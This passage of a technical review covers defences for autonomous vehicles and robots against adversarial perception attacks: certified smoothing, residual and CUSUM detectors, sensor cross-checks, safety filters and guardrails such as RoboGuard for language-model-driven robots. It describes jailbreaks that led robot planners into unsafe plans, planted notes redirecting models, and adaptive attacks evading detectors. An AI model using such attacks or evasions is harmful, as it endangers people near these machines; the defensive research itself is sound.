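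Sun, Gao and Weng also found that earlier smoothed controllers performed poorly even without an attack, because they had not trained with the noise. Their own controllers trained with it and kept most of their normal performance. For continuous movements, their certificate gives a range for each action instead of guaranteeing that it stays the same. They showed that smoothed controllers were less robust in practice than standard attacks had suggested. In the video game Freeway, a standard attack lowered their controller's score from 34 to 32, while one that accounted for the smoothing lowered it to 6.6.

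A certificate applies only to the controller that includes the noise and the voting. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that adding smoothing cut success in normal conditions to about 65%, and so recommends deploying the unsmoothed controller. The certificate gives no guarantee for that controller, so the paper uses it only to check how smoothly the trained controller behaves.

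### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives how far an input can change without changing the model's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. A classifier that always answers "clear road" would receive a certificate for every image. An adversarial example can receive one too, so a certificate does not show that an input is clean. They add that attackers who can see the certified distances can use them to guide their search for adversarial examples, and that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other protections.

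A certificate is still useful when the input has already been attacked, because distance is symmetric. Suppose the model receives an altered image with a certified radius of 0.58. If the attacker's change was smaller than that, the original image lies within the radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error, and ordinary accuracy tests can measure how often such errors happen.

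Cullen and colleagues accept that the model's answer stays the same if the attacker stays within the certified limit. The disagreement is about whether anything enforces that limit. Nothing on a public road forces an attacker to keep the total pixel change below 0.58. A limit on patch size is easier to justify, since a large pattern is more conspicuous and may not fit on the object, but an attacker can still use a bigger sign or two small ones. A certificate is therefore useful evidence about one part of the threat model. Operators should keep the certified distances private, as Cullen and colleagues recommend.

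### Training a language model to rank instructions

Developers can defend against planted notes with instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model which sources may give it orders. They create examples in which a trusted command conflicts with text from a less trusted source, such as a note on a table, and reward the model for following the trusted command. The training also has to include harmless text that the model should use, such as a medicine label or a detour sign, or the model may learn to ignore all writing.

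The evidence for robots is indirect, because the studies of planted signs and notes described earlier did not compare models with and without this training. In Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment, however, a warning in the standing instructions made the commercial models much harder to redirect. The models could therefore often tell a command from a note once they had a rule to apply, which is a reason to expect that training on the rule would help.

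This training may not work against new attacks. Notes that claimed authority were the most effective in that experiment, so a trained model has to judge a message's authority by its source, not its wording. An attacker could also search for wording and colours that defeat the trained model, just as attackers can search for a new patch after adversarial training. A fair test would therefore use notes designed to fool the trained model, as well as ordinary tasks that require reading.

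### Choosing a method

Several methods are too slow for systems that must decide quickly. A car's perception model that runs 20 times a second, for example, has 50 ms to process each frame.

| Method | Computing per decision | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Same as the plain model | Attacks the defender can produce in advance |
| Randomly varied detectors (AdROD) | 13 times the plain model if always on; otherwise 1.03 times normally and about 5 times under attack | Patches that hide real objects |
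| Diffusion cleaning | 1–2 s per image in the driving test | Images that can wait, with an attacker unaware of the cleaning |
| Randomized smoothing | Usually 100,000 runs for a certificate | Small errors in a few sensor values |
| Double masking with 64 masks | 66 to 4,161 runs | One small patch, on a robot that can pause |

For a car, the natural starting point is adversarial training with physical attacks on every type of object that would be dangerous to miss. AdROD could be added. In simulated approaches to a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, the always-on version never missed a stop, even when the car's perception ran only five times a second. The version that switches on when a tracked object vanishes occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h. A slow robot arm has time for more checks per decision, if pausing is safe.

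None of these methods helps against a convincing fake road sign or recovers information missing from the input, such as lidar points an attacker has removed. Those cases call for a second source of information or a limit on what the system may do.

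## Cross-checking sensors and raising an alarm

When an attack makes a model's output wrong, other information in the control loop may still contradict that output. A car, for example, has recent sensor readings, several sensors with overlapping measurements, and a measure of its own motion. A detector compares these and raises an alarm when they disagree by more than ordinary error would explain.

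### The residual test

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews detectors that use the residual described earlier. For example, suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s and measures the distance ten times a second. The residual normally has a standard deviation of 10 cm, which includes errors in the reading and the prediction.

1. Predict the next measurement. The last estimate was 40.0 m and the car has moved 1 m, so the prediction is 39.0 m.
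2. Subtract it from the actual reading. A reading of 39.4 m gives a residual of 0.4 m.
3. Scale by the expected noise. Here 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and squaring removes the sign, giving 16.
4. Compare the result with a threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve, normal readings exceed 10.8 only 0.1% of the time, so 16 raises an alarm. A reading of 39.3 m would have given 9 and no alarm.

For several measurements at once, the scaled value is *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*, where *r* is the list of residuals and the matrix Σ records how much each residual normally varies and how they vary together. The chi-squared test raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold. With two measurements, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 13.8.

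After each test, the estimator moves its estimate partway towards the new reading. A false offset that grows slowly can therefore shift the predictions with it, which is one reason some attacks escape every detector of this kind.

A small error that persists is easier to catch over several readings. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a detector that averages the squared values over a window. If an attacker shifts every reading by two standard deviations, a single-reading test with a threshold of 10.8 detects the shift only about 10% of the time. Without an attack, the average over ten readings is about 1 and exceeds 2.96 only 0.1% of the time. The attack raises the average to about 5. It typically passes 2.96 once five of the ten readings are false, which takes half a second.

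The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps a running total,

*S*(*t*+1) = max(0, *S*(*t*) + *r*(*t*) − *b*),

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *b* makes the total drain away in normal operation. With *b* equal to one standard deviation and *h* to five, a steady shift of two standard deviations adds one per reading and triggers the alarm after about five. A second total catches negative errors. *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves guarantees for a detector of this type, and they show the cost of a higher threshold. It reduces false alarms, but the number of readings needed to guarantee detection grows in proportion to *h*.

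A system can also check a sensor against a second sensor instead of a prediction. If two position sensors each have a standard deviation of 3 cm, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 4.2 cm, so an alarm that sounds when they differ by more than 15 cm will be false for about 0.04% of normal readings. If the first sensor's false readings drift, a prediction can drift with them, but the second sensor's readings do not.

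### Consistency over time

Some false scenes break simple physical limits. For example, a pedestrian who moves 2 m between frames 0.05 s apart would be running at 40 m/s. Learned detectors look for less obvious irregularities in how objects move, and several worked well until attackers designed inputs to evade them.

*FlyTrap* (2025) tested three such detectors on drones that follow a person by camera. The attack uses a printed umbrella to make the tracker lock onto a smaller area, so the drone flies closer to restore the person's apparent size. One detector, PercepGuard, examines the last ten tracking boxes and raises an alarm if they do not move like a pedestrian. It detected the original attack 60.7% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. An adaptive version of the umbrella reduced detection to 2.8%.

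Another detector, VOGUES, compares the tracker with a separate object detector and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. Its detection rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella also set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, so even the 52.4% rate is less useful than it sounds. The third, VisionGuard, missed the attack at every threshold tested, including some at which normal tracking triggered an alarm.

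Evading the detectors weakened the attack only slightly, if at all. For three of the four trackers, the attack's digital score fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and for the fourth it rose. These results do not show that all checks over time fail. *PhySense* combines evidence about objects and their relationships across space and time, and reports that it was resilient to adaptive attacks and was also tested in real driving.

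### Checking lidar against the car's own motion

The March 2026 attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* injects a moving false surface, so a vehicle's lidar mapping software repeatedly matches points to the wrong features and misjudges the vehicle's position. In simulations at 100 roadside positions on each of three courses, the attack caused position errors of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall.

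Two of the three algorithms already combined lidar with data from an inertial unit, and the attack still worked. Fusion blends the two sources into one estimate, and strong false evidence from the lidar can outweigh the inertial data. The proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, keeps a separate estimate from the inertial sensors and compares it with the lidar-based one. Its alarm score is

*D* = *w*₁ × (error in direction) + *w*₂ × (error in speed),

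with the weights and the threshold chosen in advance by simulation. When *D* exceeds the threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and uses dead reckoning, which means adding up its own measured movements from the last trusted position. It restarts the mapping software when the attack ends and joins the new track to the old one.

In simulation, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96), and it caught 97% of the attack-induced errors (a recall of 0.97). Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the test moments were under attack, ISD-SLAM raised false alarms in about 4% of normal moments. At that rate, nearly all alarms would be false on a road where attacks almost never happen.

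The physical experiment tested only the attack. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time indoors against an older lidar, though the 100 runs for each recording came from rerunning the software with different random starts. ISD-SLAM was not tested against an adaptive attacker, who might try to keep the false drift slow enough to pass the check. If the check tolerated a speed difference of 0.2 m/s, an attacker who could hold the drift at that speed could add 3 m of error along the road in 15 seconds.

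Dead reckoning is also useful only for a short time. At 50 km/h, a heading error of half a degree moves a car sideways by 12 cm per second, so a car with 0.85 m to spare on each side would reach the lane line in seven seconds.

### Comparing a robot's camera with its joints

A printed patch cannot change the readings from the position sensors in a robot arm's joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (November 2026) describes a defence that uses these readings to calculate where the wrist and gripper should appear in the camera image. The defence then uses the model's internal visual features to find where the model locates the robot. Many patches that work across different tasks create the features of a second robot or suppress those of the real one, so the two locations do not match.

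When the distance between them is too large, the defence finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the disagreement and hides them from the model, a few at a time. The defence needs no attack examples for training.

When OpenVLA controlled a real robot arm, it put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a patch in view. With the defence on, the attack was detected in all 20 trials and the model completed the task in 16. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 0% to 10% of its tasks under seven kinds of patch, and 42% to 75% with the defence.

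This defence did face two adaptive attacks, though only in simulation, with one model and one group of tasks. One attack was designed to preserve the robot's visual features, and the other included the detector's score in its search. The more either attack was tuned to avoid detection, the less it disturbed the robot, until it did about as much harm as a patch of random noise. This is better evidence than a test with fixed patches, but both attacks were variants of one earlier method, and another method might do more harm while still avoiding detection.

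The check can't detect a patch that makes the model mistake a cup for a bowl without affecting how it locates the arm, because the two positions still agree. If the camera gets knocked out of place, the alarm can go off because the calculation relies on the camera's old position, though an operator would want to know about that fault anyway.

On ordinary simulated images, the detector raised false alarms in 1.7% of frames for OpenVLA. If false alarms were independent, 97% of 200-frame tasks would contain at least one. Yet without an attack, OpenVLA's average success rate was 68% with or without the defence. A false alarm does little harm here because the defence responds only by hiding part of an image. The same false-alarm rate would be intolerable if each alarm made a car brake hard.

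### Cameras, lidar and lasers

Comparing a camera with lidar is harder than comparing two position sensors, because each can miss things that the other detects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of attacks that use mirrors to deceive lidar, gives the example of a real obstacle in low light that the lidar detects but the camera misses. A simple check would discard the obstacle as false. A missing detection should count as evidence against an object only if that sensor would normally have detected it at that distance and in that light.

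An attacker who can falsify the data from both sensors may make them agree. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera images and lidar points of 400 recorded scenes. The perception system accepted the false objects in 342 of them (85.5%). The test assumed that the attacker could deceive both sensors. Khan and Hasan did not build the laser equipment for the attack, and on a road an attacker would have to keep the two false objects aligned as the car moved. The detector they used, PointPillars, was designed for lidar points, so the 85.5% alone does not show how much the matching camera image contributed.

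Another kind of detector checks a single sensor's data for traces of an attack. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents one for lasers aimed at cameras, which can also disrupt the fusion of camera and lidar data. The detector combines statistical and geometric measures of the image because some laser patterns leave obvious streaks and others are subtler. It was over 90% accurate on a compact computer.

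The attacks were fixed patterns, and Vanderbilt University's summary of the work mentions no adaptive attacker. An accuracy figure also doesn't give the false-alarm rate. If the errors included flagging 10% of normal frames as attacks, a camera running at 30 frames a second would trigger three false alarms every second.

An earlier detector, *Laser Guard* (2025), filtered out about 70–75% of laser attacks on street signs. It took about 24 ms to detect laser spots and 57 ms to detect beams. Beam detection therefore takes longer than the 50 ms between frames in a system that processes 20 frames a second.

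### Comparing reports between vehicles

Cars that share data can detect a false reading that affects only one of them. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a car checks its lidar scan against a neighbour's. If the car detects an obstacle where the neighbour has a clear view and finds nothing, the car treats the obstacle as false. The method identified false and hidden obstacles in simulation, on the assumption that a laser can deceive only one car's lidar at a time.

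Sharing creates a new risk, because the neighbour may itself send false data. Suppose it correctly reports 20 objects in each of 100 frames but always omits one oncoming car. Overall, it has made 2,000 correct reports and 100 wrong ones, so it appears about 95% reliable even though it missed the oncoming car in all 100 frames. Watching for longer does not change that percentage.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, therefore keep a separate trust score for each suspicious combination of sender and object, and use the lowest score to limit the sender's overall trust. They select these combinations with a cumulative-sum test, which suits the problem because honest errors in their data were mostly brief and more than 50 m away, while an attacker often has to keep up a false report. For example, one tracker they cite runs at 30 frames a second and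 drops an established object only after 60 consecutive misses, so a detector has up to two seconds to catch the attack.

Their method then compares the sender's reports with those of other vehicles. It scored up to 0.427 higher than an earlier trust estimator on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of honest and dishonest senders. Liu and colleagues do not consider an attacker who falsely declares that an object is outside its field of view. Such a car cannot make the others believe the road is clear, but it can withhold a warning.

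The method also needs other vehicles that can see the object. In November 2026, *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* described attacks that send accurate data about areas the receiving car can check and false data only about areas it cannot see. It proposes tracking each sender over time and looking for objects that appear, vanish or jump.

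### False alarms and the cost of waiting

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds.

Requiring several alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if they are independent. The chance of three in a row is 0.001³, so a car would have one such run in about 9,300 hours of driving. But in practice false alarms come in bursts, because glare or a dirty lens affects neighbouring frames. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 108 false frames an hour form about 54 bursts, and a quarter of these last three frames or more.

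The table uses that 50% figure, an assumed car speed of 50 km/h, and an assumed 90% chance that the detector flags each attacked frame, independently of the others.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour | Average time to detect an attack | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.04 s | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.12 s | 1.7 m |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.36 s | 5.1 m |
| 15 | 0.003 | 1.29 s | 17.9 m |

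In the earlier example, the car needs 21 m to stop and would normally detect a pedestrian at 40 m, which leaves 19 m to spare. Requiring seven alarms in a row uses about a quarter of that margin. Requiring 15 uses almost all of it on average, so the alarm would often come too late. A single unflagged frame also restarts the count. A cumulative-sum test avoids this because its total falls only a little after one normal frame.

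Even the false-alarm rate in the last row may be too high for a fleet. If 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, together they would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Real attacks are probably much rarer, so almost every alarm would be false. Braking hard each time would cause some of the rear-end collisions that the system is meant to prevent. A better design responds to the first alarm with a mild step, such as easing off the accelerator and checking another sensor, and takes strong action only if the evidence persists.

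### What to do after an alarm

Detecting an attack does not by itself make the plant safe. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, found only 30 papers on recovery published from 2014 to 2023, far fewer than on detection. Their survey divides recovery methods into those that repair the inputs and keep the normal controller and those that switch to a special recovery controller.

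The first step is to drop the suspect sensor or reduce its influence. If a car's four wheel-speed sensors read 13.9, 13.9, 13.8 and 20 m/s, their average is 15.4 m/s. Ignoring the fourth gives 13.9 m/s. With only two sensors, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which reading is false. One method in the survey can reconstruct a system's state from its past readings if fewer than half of the sensors are false, so it tolerates one false sensor out of three, or two out of five. The method requires a known linear model of the system.

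The system must then estimate its state from the remaining data. Cameras, radar and lidar can all measure the distance to an obstacle, so one may be able to replace another. If no sensor can replace the compromised one, the system calculates forward from an earlier state, as ISD-SLAM does. That state should date from before the attack began, which is earlier than the alarm. If detection took 0.36 s, about 11 frames of false data may already have affected the latest estimate. Some systems therefore store a window of recent readings and commands, so that they can recalculate from a point before the attack.

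Slowing down limits the damage while the estimate is uncertain. At 30 km/h, the same car needs about 9 m to stop instead of 21 m. A recovery controller can also steer the car towards a chosen safe state, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder. But stopping is not always safe, and attackers can deliberately trigger it.

### Handing over to a person

Many designs finish by asking a human to take control, but a false perception may leave too little time to respond. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 40 m ahead in 2.9 seconds. A driver who was already watching the road might react in 1.5 seconds, leaving 19 m to brake, and the car needs 13.8 m to stop. A driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel would travel 69 m before braking. At 110 km/h, the car would travel 153 m in those five seconds.

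The system therefore has to keep the vehicle safe by itself until the person has taken over. It should start slowing down when it requests the takeover, and it needs a fallback if nobody responds. A robotaxi has no driver, and a remote operator who relies on the car's cameras may receive the same false picture as the perception model.

The person also needs to know what to distrust. A warning such as "Camera and lidar disagree about the lane ahead" is more useful than a general tone, especially if the display still shows the false scene. Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings, as with the pilots who began to silence ground-proximity warnings after repeated satellite spoofing. Handing control to a person works best for slower problems, such as when a car's position estimate has become unreliable but the car can still stay in its lane, or when a robot arm can hold still until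 someone has looked at the table.

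## Limiting what a deceived component can do

A driver may need several seconds to take over, and a stealthy attack may never trigger the takeover alarm. Designers can still limit the damage with a safety filter, a separate check that blocks or corrects a dangerous action before the machine carries it out. The filter can work without recognising the attack, but it usually needs information about the surroundings to determine whether an action is dangerous, and an attacker may have falsified that information too.

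### Limits that need no perception

Some limits work without any information about the surroundings. If an attack completely hides a pedestrian, a car limited to 30 km/h hits with 64% less energy than one travelling at 50 km/h. A robot arm with 10 kg of moving parts carries 5 joules at 1 m/s but 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. The arm's motor electronics can use readings from the joints, which a printed patch or a planted note does not affect, to enforce the lower speed and to cut the power when the arm pushes too hard against something.

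An insulin pump can have a similar limit on its dose. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the pump gives at most two units an hour. Each hour of falsely high readings could then cause a drop of up to 100 mg/dL, so the pump also needs a limit on the total dose over several hours. Both limits have to allow enough insulin for ordinary meals, and an attacker can make the pump give that much when the patient doesn't need it.

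An interlock permits an action only while a separate condition holds. On a fenced factory robot, for example, a switch on the gate cuts the motors' power when somebody opens it. The switch has its own wiring and shares no software with the robot's model, so deceiving the model doesn't disable the switch. But a home robot has no gate around it, and a slow, gentle arm can still pour hot water on someone's hand. In GRASP Lab's account, the researcher Alexander Robey says shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

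### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, thoroughly tested one stands by. A switch checks the machine's state every cycle. It has to hand over control while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe, because waiting until the danger is obvious may be too late.

At 50 km/h, the car from the earlier example needs 20.7 m to stop. If a learned planner issues a command 20 times a second, the car covers 0.7 m between commands. The switch can therefore leave the planner in charge for another cycle only if the obstacle is at least 21.4 m away. At any shorter distance, the simple controller brakes. A car that was not speeding up would then stop in time no matter how wrong the planner was, even if an attacker controlled the planner.

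Simplex protects against a faulty controller only if the switch has the true distance to the obstacle. If an attack makes the perception model report an obstacle at 60 m when it is at 20 m, and the switch relies on the same report, the switch leaves the planner in control. A radar unit with its own processor would give the switch an independent distance measurement, so an attacker would have to deceive the radar as well. However, false radar echoes might cause some needless braking.

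### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, whereas a control barrier function can correct commands gradually. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, set out the method. The designer chooses a function *h* of the system's state *x* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter accepts a command *u* only if

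*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. From the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's.

Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, the designer can use *h* = *d* − 0.5. As the robot approaches, *h* falls at the robot's speed. With α(*h*) = *h*, the condition becomes

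speed ≤ *d* − 0.5,

with speed in metres per second. The robot may approach at 1.5 m/s from 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. If the planner asks for 0.3 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 0.8 m from the person.

α also has to suit the machine. With α(*h*) = 4*h*, the robot could approach at 2 m/s from 1 m away, but it would then have to brake at 8 m/s² to keep to the condition. A robot that can brake at only 3 m/s² would get too close. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guarantees of humanoid robots' safety filters hold only if such settings suit the task and surroundings, and that an emergency stop can itself make a humanoid fall.

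### Adding a margin for perception error

A real robot has only an estimate *x̂* of its state. Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust version assumes that the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, and requires

*ḣ*(*x̂*, *u*) − ε(*L*₁ + *L*₂‖*u*‖) ≥ −α(*h*(*x̂*)).

*L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how sensitive the original condition is to errors in the state, and ‖*u*‖ is the size of the command. The margin can grow with the command because a strong command based on a wrong estimate can push the system in a dangerous direction. If ε is zero, the condition reduces to the original one. For the wheeled robot, the formula subtracts ε from the measured distance. With ε = 0.3 m, the speed limit at a measured distance of 1 m falls from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s.

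For the car, let *h* be the distance to the obstacle minus the 20.7 m stopping distance. With an error bound of 2 m, the filter starts braking at an estimated distance of 22.7 m. If the obstacle is really 2 m closer than that, the car still just stops in time.

Suppose an attack makes the obstacle seem 10 m farther away than it is, so the true distance is 12.7 m when the estimate is 22.7 m. The car travels 6.9 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 5.8 m. It hits the obstacle at √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 5.8) = 10.6 m/s, or about 38 km/h. Without any margin it would have hit at about 43 km/h, so a margin meant for ordinary errors does little against a much larger error.

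| False extra distance | Impact speed with no margin | With a 2 m margin | With a 10 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 19 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 5 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h | Stops in time |
| 10 m | 43 km/h | 38 km/h | Stops in time |
| 15 m | 50 km/h | 49 km/h | 30 km/h |

The 10 m margin would make a car with accurate readings stop 10 m short of every obstacle. In city traffic, the car would block junctions, and other drivers would pull into the gap. No margin helps against a hiding attack, because the car doesn't detect the obstacle and so has no distance to correct.

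Delays also use up the margin. At 50 km/h, a reading 0.2 s old puts a stationary obstacle 2.8 m too far away, which exceeds the 2 m bound. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) reports simulations with noisy and delayed obstacle data. Noise greatly increased collisions when the robots used one filter, while the control barrier function stayed relatively stable. Delays affected both safety and how well the robots did their tasks. The results are preliminary, but they show that a filter's performance with clean data doesn't predict its performance with false data.

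### Calculating the error bound during operation

Engineers can estimate ε by testing the perception model on ordinary data, but the resulting bound is weak evidence about errors an attacker chooses. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead calculates a bound for each new observation while the system runs.

1. Verification software works out the range of estimates the perception model could have produced from the true image, assuming that the attacker changed each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.
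2. The filter widens this range by the model's ordinary error. The true state must then lie somewhere inside it.
3. If the planner's command is safe for every state in the range, even with the worst expected disturbance, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes the command with the best worst-case outcome.

GUARDIAN resembles a Simplex switch, except that it checks a whole range of possible states instead of one. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing by camera, an attack on the images steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each check took 0.032 s of the 0.1 s between commands.

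Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three kinds of barrier function on a very simple system. Under a moderate attack, the measurement-robust filter was safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN. Under a stronger attack, it sometimes found no command that met its condition, so designers have to decide what the machine should do in that case. Dean and colleagues mention a common solution, which is to let the filter violate the condition at a penalty so that it always returns a command. Reviewers should check whether a product does this, because such a filter can pass an unsafe command without reporting a failure.

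GUARDIAN's guarantee still depends on an assumed limit on how much each pixel changes, so it does not cover a printed patch. The taxiing test used images of only 8 by 16 pixels. The amount of advance calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's state, so the method is not yet practical for a robot with many joints.

### Filters for compromised sensors

A designer can assume that the attacker controls only some of the sensors, instead of limiting the size of the error. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of attack patterns, each a set of sensors whose readings might be false. For each pattern, the filter keeps an estimate of the robot's state that ignores those sensors. It then looks for one command that is safe according to all the estimates. If there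 is none, it compares the estimates and discards those that look inconsistent.

In a simulation, an attacker falsified one of a robot's two satellite receivers. The robot avoided a pedestrian when it used this method, but hit the pedestrian when it used an ordinary learned barrier function. The guarantee requires plenty of spare sensors, because the rest must still determine the robot's state after the filter ignores those in any two patterns. The method also needs more computing as patterns are added, since it makes one estimate for each pattern and another for each pair. Two patterns need three estimates, and ten need 55.

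*Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier filter that uses lidar and a map to identify which navigation sensor is giving false readings. For each sensor, the filter calculates what a drone's lidar should record at the position the sensor reports, and drops the sensor if the actual scan doesn't match. Because the scan itself may contain false points, the filter also tries leaving out one narrow sector at a time. With one sensor wrong by 20 m, a simulated drone using the filter avoided all obstacles, whereas one that relied on the wrong sensor flew into the unsafe area.

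That method assumes an attacker can falsify lidar points only within an angle of about 8°. A year later, Sato and colleagues injected points across 82° on one older lidar, so the assumption does not hold for every sensor.

Both filters mainly protect a machine's estimate of its own position. The pedestrian in the first simulation stood at a known place, and the second filter had a map of the drone's surroundings. Neither result shows what would happen if an attack hid the pedestrian.

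### Checking a language model's plan

A barrier function needs a formula for the unsafe states, which is hard to write for a rule such as "do not block an emergency exit". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which handles such rules in two stages.

In the first stage, a second language model receives the designer's general rules and the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the routes between them. The model turns the rules into precise conditions for that place. If the map shows a person in region 3, "do not harm people" might become "never enter region 3". This model never receives the user's messages, so a jailbreak in them cannot reach it directly.

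In the second stage, conventional software translates the robot's plan into formal logic and checks it against those conditions. The software lets the plan go ahead if it meets them and otherwise replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage always enforces the conditions it receives, so the remaining failures come from the first stage. The language model may miss a condition, for instance by failing to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

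The RoboGuard tests used 70 malicious requests in three kinds of simulated environment, with 210 trials for each attack. The strongest jailbreak got the unguarded planner to carry out unsafe plans 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard cut this to under 2.5%. When the attackers could also see RoboGuard's internal state and the robot's map, they succeeded 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the jailbreak worked in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it, although a sample that small is still compatible with a true success rate of about 8% with RoboGuard.

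All these attacks used words rather than a falsified map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures. RoboGuard's response depended on the map in one of their demonstrations, where a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. As long as the map contained no person, RoboGuard set no condition and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard stopped it from approaching.

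If an attack had kept that person off the map, RoboGuard would have had nothing to enforce. A false map defeats every rule that depends on the false entry but leaves the other rules working, and a separate collision-avoidance system might still stop the robot. A false map can also make RoboGuard reject a safe plan, for example by showing a nonexistent person in region 3.

A newer system, CORE, gets its rules from camera images. According to *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model identifies what is unsafe in the current scene, the software marks the safe area in the image, and a barrier function keeps the robot inside it. This helps where nobody has prepared rules, but a false image could corrupt the rules as well as the plan. If an edited image showed an apple instead of a doll, as in the RoboSpoof tests, nothing obvious in the image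 would lead CORE to forbid the knife.

### The case for several checks, and the cost

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need layers of safety checks that take account of context. Hamed Hassani, one of the researchers, says in GRASP Lab's summary of the paper that "safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." The summary lists explicit rules in the model's standing instructions, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that covers safety.

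*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one check on a robot's plans and another on each movement. The checks are separate because a collision filter cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. In the proposed design, every command must pass the movement check before it reaches the motors.

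As with pairs of sensors, the benefit depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. In RoboGuard's tests, the planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, so the same blind spot could affect both. Using a model from another company may not solve the problem, because different companies' models can share training data, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Extra checks also block more safe plans. Two independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of safe plans together reject almost 10%, and four reject about 19%. A slow check on the plan adds a delay, during which the faster movement check has to keep the robot safe.

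Kim and colleagues illustrate excessive caution with a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its hand. They suggest coordinating the checks. The movement check could keep the robot 1 m from the child instead of the usual 0.3 m while the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

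Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't measure how much safer the extra layers make a robot. The case for using both kinds of check is still convincing, because neither can replace the other. It is weaker for a third or fourth check of the same kind, which would cause more false rejections and may catch little that the others miss.

### When the attacker wants the machine to stop

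If a machine stops whenever something seems wrong, an attacker can stop it by making something seem wrong. This may not require false data. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for ordinary roadside objects, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles, that make a self-driving car abandon its trip. They tested three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware and found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

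One flaw was that the planner added a fixed safety buffer around every obstacle, including those beside the road. If the buffers left too little width for the car, the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. The perception model had made no mistake, so adversarial training or cross-checking sensors would not have helped, but letting the car pass slowly with a smaller buffer might have.

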